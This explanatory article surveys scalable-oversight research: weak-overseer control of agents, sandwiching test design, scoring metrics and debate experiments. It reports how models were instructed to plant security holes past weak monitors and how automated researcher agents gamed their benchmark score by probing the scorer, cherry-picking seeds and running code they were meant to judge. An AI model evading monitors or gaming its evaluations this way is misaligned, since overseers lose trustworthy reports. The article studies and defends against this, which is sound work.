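ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the most detail about a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. The project team interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools, but the page reports no deployed AI controller with a proven safety limit.

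Work outside the programme suggests that the new direction is practical. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of parts of the Signal messaging protocol in four weeks. The proofs failed, as they should, for older versions with known faults. This is evidence that AI can help verify software, which has a precise meaning that engineers can specify, but not that anyone can verify the AI itself.

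### A weaker guarantee for agents

If a proof about every action is out of reach, an engineer can still try to limit how often an agent causes harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this without a world model or access to the agent's weights. At each step, the agent proposes several actions $a$ and gives each a utility $U(a)$. One of them is a baseline $a_0$ that the method assumes to be harmless, such as doing nothing. Weaker models act as overseers and score every action, and the method adds up how far their scores differ from those for the baseline:

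$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

It then picks the action with the highest $U(a) - \lambda\Delta(a)$, where $\lambda$ sets the level of caution. Suppose a thorough code change has utility 0.9 and penalty 2, and the baseline, a minimal change, has utility 0.3. The method picks the thorough change if $\lambda$ is below 0.3.

After each action, the method observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts its caution:

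$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the engineer will accept and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

Let $\bar\lambda$ be the level of caution at which the agent always takes the baseline. Above this level there are no losses, so $\lambda$ can never rise past $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps then gives

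$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\bar\lambda$ is 0.3, the limit is 9% after 100 steps and 5.4% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, provided that:

- the baseline never causes a loss;
- the method learns the loss after each action, although it tolerates some noise and delay;
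- every other action has a positive penalty.

The last condition can fail if all the overseers give a hidden backdoor the same score as the baseline, in which case no amount of caution rules out the backdoor.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three code changes for each problem. In about half the cases, Sonnet had secret instructions to put a security hole in the most thorough change. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each change, and each copy saw only four other files from the project. The baseline was the change written with the least effort.

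| Method | Changes with a planted hole | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough change | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted holes stayed close to or below the target, but this is weak evidence that the overseers noticed them. Picking the thorough change at random for 9% of the problems and the baseline for the rest would also give a 5% rate of holes, and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers' advantage over this random choice is about two problems out of 300 at the 5% rate, and about four at 21%. The feedback on losses was probably the main reason the rate stayed near or below the target.

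In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played text games with moral choices. In one game, a 10% target reduced the rate of avoidable ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. However, other copies of Sonnet 4.5 judged what counted as a violation, so this feedback did not come from a weaker overseer.

A limit on the average also allows failures to cluster. With a 5% target, 1,000 harmless steps under the basic update rule lower $\lambda$ so far that more than 50 harmful actions in a row may follow before it returns to its starting level. The software test prevented such a drop by keeping $\lambda$ at or above zero. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to rare catastrophes, where even one failure is too many.

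The method also needs someone to find out afterwards whether an action was harmful. In the software test this was easy, because the researchers had arranged for the security holes themselves. In deployment, a hole that nobody discovers counts as a loss of zero, which makes the method less cautious.

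## Designing a test in which the overseer knows less than the system

Anyone who tests an oversight protocol has to know the right answers, as Overman and Bayati did with their planted security holes, and has to keep them from the overseer. But scalable oversight is meant for problems whose answers nobody knows, so a test has to use problems that somebody can solve but the overseer cannot solve alone.

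### Sandwiching

The standard design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. The model is more capable than the non-expert overseers but less capable than the experts who score the result. The overseers try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. In one of Cotra's examples, people who barely know French try to train a model to translate it as well as bilingual trainers could.

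Bowman and colleagues describe the research as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, experts compare the result with a model trained under their own supervision, and the researchers improve the method and start again. The goal is a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to correct mistakes once systems outperform everyone.

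A good sandwiching project meets four conditions:

- The researchers have a trustworthy measure of success, such as expert verdicts or known answers.
- The model can do the task better than the overseers can.
- Simple methods leave room for improvement, mainly because the model does not apply what it knows. Ideally, a larger model would do no better.
- The researchers have a plausible method for closing the gap.

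To check the third condition, researchers can train the model on a modest number of expert answers. If its score rises from 60% to 80%, the model had abilities that simple questioning did not bring out. If the score stays at 60%, the model probably lacks the ability, so a better oversight protocol would have little to bring out.

### Ways to create the gap

| Source of the gap | What it imitates well | What it leaves out |
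|---|---|---|
| Withholding a text | evidence that only the model has seen | ideas the overseer could not follow even with the evidence |
| Limiting time | work that costs too much to check | problems that more time would not solve |
| Giving non-experts expert questions | missing knowledge and training | a gap of fixed size, since people's knowledge varies |
| Using a weaker model as overseer | a gap that researchers can widen step by step | human habits, such as trusting a confident machine |
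| Hiding some of an agent's actions | long runs that nobody can read in full | an agent that chooses what to hide |

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is a reading test that suits the first two methods. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that average about 5,000 tokens. For each question, five people had 40 seconds to search the text and another five seconds to answer. Most of the five answered incorrectly on half of the questions. With unlimited time, the majority vote of three new readers matched the reference answer on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions. Ordinary readers can therefore supply the reference answers, and the experimenter can create the gap in knowledge by withholding the text or limiting the time. But an overseer who sees the right paragraph can usually understand it, unlike the reader with school mathematics, who had all six pages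 of the proof and still could not judge it.

GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, comes closer to a situation in which the overseer knows less than the system. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, experts with PhDs scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%. Guessing would give 25%. Web access did not make up for the non-experts' lack of specialist training.

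Weaker models can give thousands of verdicts cheaply, which makes them useful for pilot studies. But they may make the same mistakes as the supervised model if both learned from similar text. Researchers also learn little from them about automation bias, the human tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct.

AISI suggests benchmarks for agents in which the judge sees only some of the agent's actions. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 edits, one of them harmful, and the judge reads 50 at random. The judge has a 25% chance of reading the harmful edit. If the agent can predict which edits the judge will read, it can put the harmful one elsewhere, and the chance falls to zero. A benchmark that always hides actions at random would not test whether the agent can evade the judge in this way.

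### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues tested Cotra's idea in 2022 with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had fine-tuned as a chat assistant. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other used QuALITY and gave people five minutes, which was too short to read the text, while the model had all of it.

Ten people took part, five on each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with the model in any way they liked, then a different 100 without help. After each answer, they saw the correct one. The test needed people who did worse than the model, so Bowman and colleagues excluded the best person in each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both higher than the model.

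| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A separate model chose the best of the 20 attempts, and the vote gave more weight to confident people. MMLU's creators estimated the 90% figure rather than measuring it.

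People working with the model did better than people alone or the model alone. On MMLU, they learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some reset the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. On QuALITY, they asked the model for quotations and searched the text for them.

The same four people answered all the questions in a task. The standard error for a person with the model on MMLU is between 2 and 4 points, depending on how much their answers agreed. Their lead of almost 10 points over the model alone is therefore probably real, but four people are too few to show how well others would do.

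They were also too confident. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, it reached the maximum on 89 questions and was right on 88% of them.

Bowman and colleagues declined to conclude that simple conversation would be enough to oversee more capable systems. The questions were unambiguous and multiple-choice, and the model had probably seen similar ones in training. Nobody trained the model further on what participants got from it, and it may have known things that simple questions did not bring out. Showing participants the correct answers removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, deciding without feedback when a method is reliable enough to use. Excluding the two best participants made it harder to find cases where the model's help was useless. Participants also sometimes accepted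 false claims that sounded plausible.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People were significantly less likely to answer correctly when their conversation with the model went beyond one turn. Much of the gain may have come from people simply answering the question themselves when they knew the answer and accepting the model's answer when they didn't.

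A rough calculation shows how far this rule could go. Suppose a person knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. An unaided score of 57.2% then means

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.572, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k \approx 0.43.$$

If this person accepts the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, the combined accuracy is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76.$$

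The participants scored 75.4%. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, but the actual score was 76.8%. Checking quotations may have helped, although chance could also explain the difference.

The calculation assumes that people know which answers they know, and that the model is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the ones they can. If the questions people can't answer are also harder for the model, the rule achieves less and cross-examination accounts for more of the gain. Even so, a team can beat both of its members when the person never detects a mistake by the model. This kind of gain disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

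### How these tests age

A sandwiching test works only while the model performs worse than the experts. Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU, which leaves little of the gap between model and experts that Bowman and colleagues used.

GPQA's creators designed it for experiments on scalable oversight, according to LabIndex, an unsigned index of benchmarks. Non-experts scored 34% and experts 65%, which left plenty of room for a model to score in between. But OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The five other models in its table scored between 92.6% and 95.3%.

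The human scores for Diamond are less clear. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, says the subset contains questions that expert validators got right and at most one of three non-experts got right. Non-experts therefore averaged at most 33.3%. Artificial Analysis lists the 65% and 34% under Diamond, but those scores must come from a larger set of questions. For experts on Diamond, the UK government's evaluation page *GPQA* gives 69.7%, while LabIndex gives 81.3%.

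GPT-6 Astra scores well above both figures, so experts of this kind can no longer judge its answers. If an expert scores 81.3%, the higher figure, Astra is right on at least 82% of the questions that only one of them answers correctly. An expert who overruled Astra would therefore usually be making a mistake.

Overseers can still be scored against the answer key, but the model makes few mistakes for them to find. An overseer who accepts every answer scores 96%, and a perfect one could correct only eight answers. Some of those eight may not be the model's mistakes. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions may be invalid.

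Researchers can bring the system's ability back between that of non-experts and experts by supervising a weaker model. In the UK government's run, GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on Diamond, which falls in that range. However, this doesn't directly test oversight of the strongest systems. Researchers can instead instruct a strong model to argue for a wrong answer half the time, so that an overseer who accepts every answer is right only 50% of the time. This works even if the model can answer every question correctly, but a model instructed to mislead may behave differently from one that misleads without being told to.

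AISI wants datasets on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. Such tasks would stay useful for longer. Withholding a text from the overseer also keeps the overseer's disadvantage constant as models improve, but it doesn't ensure that the model will keep making mistakes for the overseer to catch.

### Planning a new test

A pilot with about 100 new questions can show whether a task is suitable. It is unsuitable if the overseers already do as well as the model, or if the model makes almost no errors for them to catch. Bowman and colleagues' two exclusions suggest that researchers should also screen participants on separate questions and fix the cut-off in advance, so that the results cannot influence who stays in.

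The reference answers need to be checked as carefully as the questions. Pang and colleagues combined the question writer's answer with those of three to five people who had read the full text. They kept a question only if more than half of these answers agreed and most readers found the question clear, which removed 12% of the questions. On about 4% of all the questions, the final answer differed from the writer's. Without this check, overseers who answered those questions correctly would have been marked wrong.

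Some tasks are too broad for any one expert. A cardiologist may be able to say that a patient's condition is not heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial answers, called complementary labels. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A wrong answer from the system then matches the excluded option a third of the time, and a correct one never does. If $m$ is the share of matches, the estimated accuracy is

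$$1 - 3m.$$

If matches occur on 5% of questions, the system is about 85% accurate. At that accuracy, the method needs about 3.4 times as many questions to reach the same precision as it would with full answers. Its estimate is also wrong if experts exclude some wrong options more readily than others.

A new protocol has to beat more than the unaided overseer. If the model has read a text that the overseer has not, almost any conversation between them will pass on useful information, so this baseline is too easy to beat. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* points out that simply trusting the model can be too hard a baseline. Current models are truthful enough that trusting them can beat any protocol with weak judges, even though it involves no oversight. A test should therefore include both baselines, an ordinary conversation with the model, and a ceiling set by experts or people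 with full access. The choice of score also matters and is covered in the next section.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a method's measured benefit depends on the baseline. In its sandwich experiment, a non-expert client wants a website, and a model writes the requirements document. The method asks the client multiple-choice questions about one part of the site at a time. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the document covered 55.4% of the client's intended requirements, compared with 35.9% after an open conversation, a relative improvement of 54%. But Google's coding tool covered 46.4% without asking the client anything. Compared with that, the improvement is 19%, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is only about 4%.

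DeepSeek-R1 played the client in most of these tests, and its instructions included the full list of requirements. Zhou and colleagues checked its behaviour against real users, but a client with a complete list may recognise the right option more reliably than one with only a vague idea of its requirements.

Payment can also change what a test measures. Pang and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer, while Bowman and colleagues paid by the hour. If overseers earn a bonus for each correct verdict and the model is right 75% of the time, they can earn three quarters of the maximum by accepting every answer without checking. A larger bonus for correctly rejecting an answer encourages them to check. At this accuracy, that bonus should be less than three times the bonus for correctly accepting an answer, because at three times, rejecting everything would pay as much as accepting everything.

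### How many judgements

Suppose overseers are right 75% of the time under one protocol and 80% under another. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. For accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}090.$$

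Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, from 75% to 85%, takes about 250 judgements per condition, while detecting one of 2.5 points takes about 4,500. Bowman and colleagues had 400 per task and condition. Even if these had been independent, they would have been enough to detect only a difference of about eight points or more. That is enough to show that the model helped, but not to choose between two good protocols.

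Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are better overseers than others. If each person answers 20 questions and the correlation between two of their results is 0.05, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$. The test then needs about 2,130 judgements, or 107 people, per condition. Because questions also differ in difficulty, it is better to use many questions than to ask hundreds of people the same few. For the same reason, it is better to use the same set of questions in both conditions.

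Comparing overseers' accuracy with a fixed value takes less data. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to test whether overseers could beat a model with a known accuracy of 75%. They calculated that this sample size gave them 85% power to detect a small effect. In the example above, comparing 80% with a fixed 75% would take about 560 judgements in total.

The required number of judgements rises again if the aim is to measure how well overseers catch the model's mistakes. If the model is right 75% of the time, only a quarter of the judgements are about wrong answers, so collecting 1,090 of those takes about 4,360 judgements per condition. The researchers could add more wrong answers, but overseers who know that half the answers are wrong will be more suspicious than people supervising a model that is usually right.

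## Scoring an oversight method

Researchers mainly use three scores to judge an oversight method, and a method can do well on any of them for reasons other than good oversight. Judge accuracy measures how often the overseer's verdicts are correct, but an overseer who accepts every answer from a reliable model will usually be right without checking anything. Performance gap recovered measures how well a model performs after training on a weaker supervisor's labels. Agent score difference measures whether a protocol rewards the supervised model for honesty.

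### Judge accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of questions on which the overseer, or judge, reaches the reference answer. If the model is right on a share $m$ of the questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = m\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-m)\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ is the judge's accuracy on questions the model gets right and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ is the judge's accuracy on those it gets wrong.

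Suppose the model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge working alone is right on 60% of those 90 and 60% of the other 10. The judge then gets 54 + 6 = 60 questions right. If the judge sees the model's answers and accepts them all, the judge's accuracy rises to 90%. But on the 10 questions the model got wrong, the judge's score falls from six to zero.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this effect in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They took questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The questions the model got right therefore account for $0.377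 \times 17.4 \approx 6.6$ of the 9.9 points gained.

Giving the judge more information doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found in fact-checking experiments that people tended to rely too much on the assistant's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with a confidence level.

Judge accuracy also depends on who chooses the answer a model argues for. In a protocol called consultancy, one model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a version in which the consultant chooses its own answer and weaker language models act as judges. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant chose the right answer or the wrong one.

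Suppose a judge follows the consultant 90% of the time regardless, and each question has two possible answers. If the consultant chooses correctly 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If the experimenters assign the consultant's answer at random, the same judge scores 50%. If the consultant chooses its own answer, a better consultant raises the judge's score, although the judge is no better at spotting mistakes. With random assignment, a more persuasive consultant can lower the judge's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were therefore wrong more often.

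A benchmark can expose this by reporting $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ separately. A judge who accepts everything then scores 100% and 0%.

### Performance gap recovered

Developers also need to know what happens when they train a model on an overseer's verdicts. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this with a small language model in place of the human overseer. Their experiment has three steps:

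1. Train the small model on correct labels. Its test score is the weak score.
2. Have the small model label new examples and train a larger model on those labels. The larger model's score is the weak-to-strong score.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}.$$

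With a weak score of 60, a ceiling of 90 and a weak-to-strong score of 75, the PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. The PGR is 0 if the larger model does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

The larger model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from its original training data, so the labels may only have to indicate which task to do. But with enough training on the weak labels, it would also learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and the PGR would fall to 0.

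Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. On the language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. This rose to nearly 80% when they changed the training objective to reward confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the supervisor's labels. In chess, the PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in ability. For human preferences, the task closest to how developers train chatbots, the PGR was usually about 10%.

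Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment probably makes the problem look easier than supervising superhuman models:

- **Imitation.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a model trained on human judgements might simply reproduce them, mistakes included. The larger models in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the largest ones copied their supervisors' mistakes least.
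- **Leakage.** The original training data contained human work on similar tasks, so the larger models had already seen examples of good performance. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in any training data in this way, which could make it harder to bring out.

They tested the second concern with images. An older image classifier, AlexNet, supervised a model that had learned from pictures without labels, and that model still did much better than AlexNet. They did not test whether a model of human preferences with a high PGR would remain reliable as the reward in reinforcement learning, where another model is rewarded for finding its mistakes.

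A high PGR can also overstate the supervisor's contribution. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents a method that used no external labels but matched training on correct labels in tests of truthfulness and grade-school mathematics. Its PGR is therefore about 1 with no supervision. A control without the weak labels would show how much the supervisor contributes. If the larger model in the example above reaches 84 with the weak labels and 80 without them, the PGR is 0.8, but it would be 0.67 without the supervisor.

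The PGR becomes unstable when the gap between the weak score and the ceiling is small. With a weak score of 88 and a ceiling of 90, one extra point changes the PGR by 0.5. The PGR is negative when the larger model does worse than its supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the supervisor learned from one kind of image and labelled another, and the larger model did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of image corruption.

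### Agent score difference

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, also titled *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) propose measuring what the supervised model, or agent, gains by telling the truth. The agent answers the same question in two separate runs. In one it argues for the true answer, and $p_\top$ is the probability the judge then gives that answer. In the other it argues for a false answer, and $p_\bot$ is the probability the judge gives the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is

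$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot.$$

Suppose the true answer to a sum is 36. After the honest argument, the judge gives 36 a probability of 0.8. After a dishonest argument for 24, the judge gives 24 a probability of 0.6. The two numbers come from different runs, so they need not add up to 1. The ASD is

$$\log 0.8 - \log 0.6 \approx 0.29.$$

The ASD is positive, so training on the judge's verdicts would encourage honesty. If the dishonest argument had persuaded the judge with probability 0.9, the ASD would be about $-0.12$, and training would encourage lying.

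Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is not a fair way to compare protocols. In consultancy, it depends on an assumption about which answer the agent will argue for, as the earlier example of 82% and 50% shows. If the agent chooses freely, the judge's accuracy stays high only while models remain mostly truthful. In debate, judges always hear the case for the right answer, whereas in consultancy with random assignment, half the time they hear only the case for the wrong one.

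ASD avoids these assumptions by testing both answers. If the judge believes whatever the agent argues, then $p_\top = p_\bot = 1$ and ASD is zero, however truthful the agent is. ASD and judge accuracy give the same information only when two identical debaters argue at the same time, because the judge then sees the same debate in both runs and $p_\bot = 1 - p_\top$.

The benchmark's first experiment used 100 grade-school mathematics questions, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the judge, and the agents were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. To avoid infinite values, the researchers replaced the logarithms with squared errors. Their formula then simplifies to $2(p_\top - p_\bot)$, which ranges from $-2$ to 2.

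| Protocol | What the judge sees | Average ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | arguments for both answers | 1.37–1.42 |
| No help | only the question and the two answers | 1.24 |
| Propaganda | one argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | one side, which the judge can question | 0.28–0.37 |

"Propaganda", a simple model of reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave the agent no more incentive to be honest than a judge who ignored the agent. The unaided judge's 1.24 means that it gave the true answer an average probability of about 81%. Simultaneous debate raised this to about 85%. The improvement is modest and comes from a small test with one judge model, and the researchers call the experiment demonstrative.

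They explain consultancy's poor result by saying that questioning the agent makes the judge easier to manipulate. But the consultants also had different instructions, under which their only goal was to convince the judge and the correctness of their arguments did not matter. A fairer test would give the agents in both one-sided protocols the same instructions.

The logarithmic version of ASD can mislead when probabilities are low. Compare a judge with $p_\top = 0.8$ and $p_\bot = 0.6$ to one with $p_\top = 0.2$ and $p_\bot = 0.1$:

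| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic ASD | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Squared-error ASD | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average probability of the true answer | 60% | 55% |

The second judge mostly disbelieves whatever the agent argues, but has the higher logarithmic ASD. Using squared error instead reverses the ranking, so researchers should choose the version before they see the results.

The average ASD can also be high even if an agent would score better by lying on some questions. Suppose the ASD is 2.2 on 99 questions and $-2.2$ on the hundredth. The average is still about 2.15, but an agent that recognises the hundredth question can score higher by lying on it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst ASD, because accepting a single piece of vulnerable code could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that their agents lied only because a prompt told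 them to.

### Agents that improved the score and gamed it

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an April experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for training methods with a higher PGR. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the stronger model was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Each agent could run experiments, share findings with the others and send its predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

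Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 after another five days, which took 800 hours of combined work and cost about $18,000. The comparison does not isolate research skill, because the agents could run far more experiments and submit as many results as they liked.

Those results were for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Anthropic then applied the best method to mathematics and coding tasks, which the agents had not worked on. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

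A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the result by half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. It is therefore unclear whether the method that scored 0.97 would have worked at that scale.

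The agents also found ways to raise the score that had nothing to do with supervision:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and told the stronger model to choose it.
- In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge and read off whether they worked.
- Some trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
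- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted and checked whether the PGR had risen, which revealed the correct label.

The last trick works because an exact score contains information about every test question. With 1,000 questions and a 30-point gap between the weak score and the ceiling, correcting one answer raises the PGR by about 0.003. Rounding the score to two decimals would make the trick harder, but an agent could still bring its score close to a rounding boundary and then change one answer at a time.

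Choosing the best-scoring seed can matter more. If the choice of seed typically shifts a result by one point, the best of 100 runs will be about 2.5 points above average, which adds 0.08 to the PGR in the same example.

Anthropic detected these entries and disqualified them. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

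Other benchmarks have the same weakness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. Where the researchers could compare runs with and without a shortcut, the shortcut inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00.

### Protecting the score

Benchmark builders should keep some tasks out of development entirely, because a harder test set from the same subject may not be enough. In Anthropic's mathematics and coding tests, some shortcuts also worked on the harder questions set aside to check whether methods generalised. Human researchers need held-out tasks too. Burns and colleagues compared their results with the correct labels many times while developing their methods, so they kept GPT-4 and about half the language tasks out of development. They also found that using correct labels only to decide when to stop training raised the performance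 gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks by 10 percentage points over a legitimate stopping rule.

The system should also have no access to the scoring process. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) redesigned the setup for a study in which agents trained models to reduce problems such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, so they could no longer change individual test answers. A separate program ran the tests, and the operating system blocked access to the data for one hidden benchmark.

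The score was a geometric mean across several benchmarks. If a method closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent cannot make up for failure on one test by exploiting another. A method also failed if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

Even then, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. The scoring program could prevent this by returning the old score for an identical submission. Chen and colleagues also used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to test further. This choice favours methods that were lucky on that benchmark, so for the final check they relied on another test that had played no part in the choice.

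People still have to inspect the methods and the records of how the agents found them. In the newer study, Claude Opus 4.8 checked 1,601 records and found attempted cheating in 39, or 2.4%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that this check caught most attempts, because the agents' written reasoning still tends to reveal them. But the same model powered the agents, so the checker may share their blind spots. People could estimate how much it missed by reading a random sample of the remaining records. If 1% of those contained undetected cheating, a sample of 300 would include at least one case about 95% of the time, although the reader would still have to recognise it.

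## What tests of debate and critique have found

An overseer who cannot judge an answer alone may be able to judge it with help from a model, through debate, consultancy or critique.

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a question about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. One debater argued, correctly, that the policy restricted an existing market, and the other argued that it only supported exploratory research. Each wrote three statements of up to 100 words and could answer the other's earlier points. The judge then chose a side. A judge who thinks supersonic airliners never existed would probably start out on the wrong side.

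In consultancy, the judge questions a single model. If the experimenters have assigned it the claim about exploratory research, the judge can ask whether a supersonic airliner ever carried passengers, but no second model can contradict the reply. In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer.

In critique, a model points out flaws in an answer. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts from zero and replaces that value whenever it meets a larger one. A critic might object that the program returns 0 instead of −3 for the list −3, −5. The judge can confirm this by hand, even without knowing how to write the program.

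### When only the debaters have the text

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried short debates on QuALITY, the reading test described earlier, but the debates did not improve judges' accuracy. A year later, Michael and colleagues got the first encouraging results by giving the text to the debaters and hiding it from human judges. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) note in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the benefit depended on skilled human debaters and did not appear when GPT-4 debated.

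In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate improved judges' accuracy when stronger language models were the debaters. Making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further, which was not true of consultants. Debate has therefore outperformed assigned consultancy with both human and model debaters, but the evidence from tests where judges can't see the source text comes mainly from the QuALITY dataset.

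When the judge cannot read the whole text, a debater who has it can quote the sentence that settles the question. The judge usually understands the quotation, and the opponent has no such sentence to quote. This advantage shrinks when the judge can read the whole text. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of debate's earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better.

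A gap in reasoning is harder to close. If two experts disagree about a step in a proof, a reader who knows only school mathematics may not be able to follow either argument. Debate then helps the reader only if one expert can reduce the dispute to something the reader can check, such as a counterexample.

### When the judge can see everything

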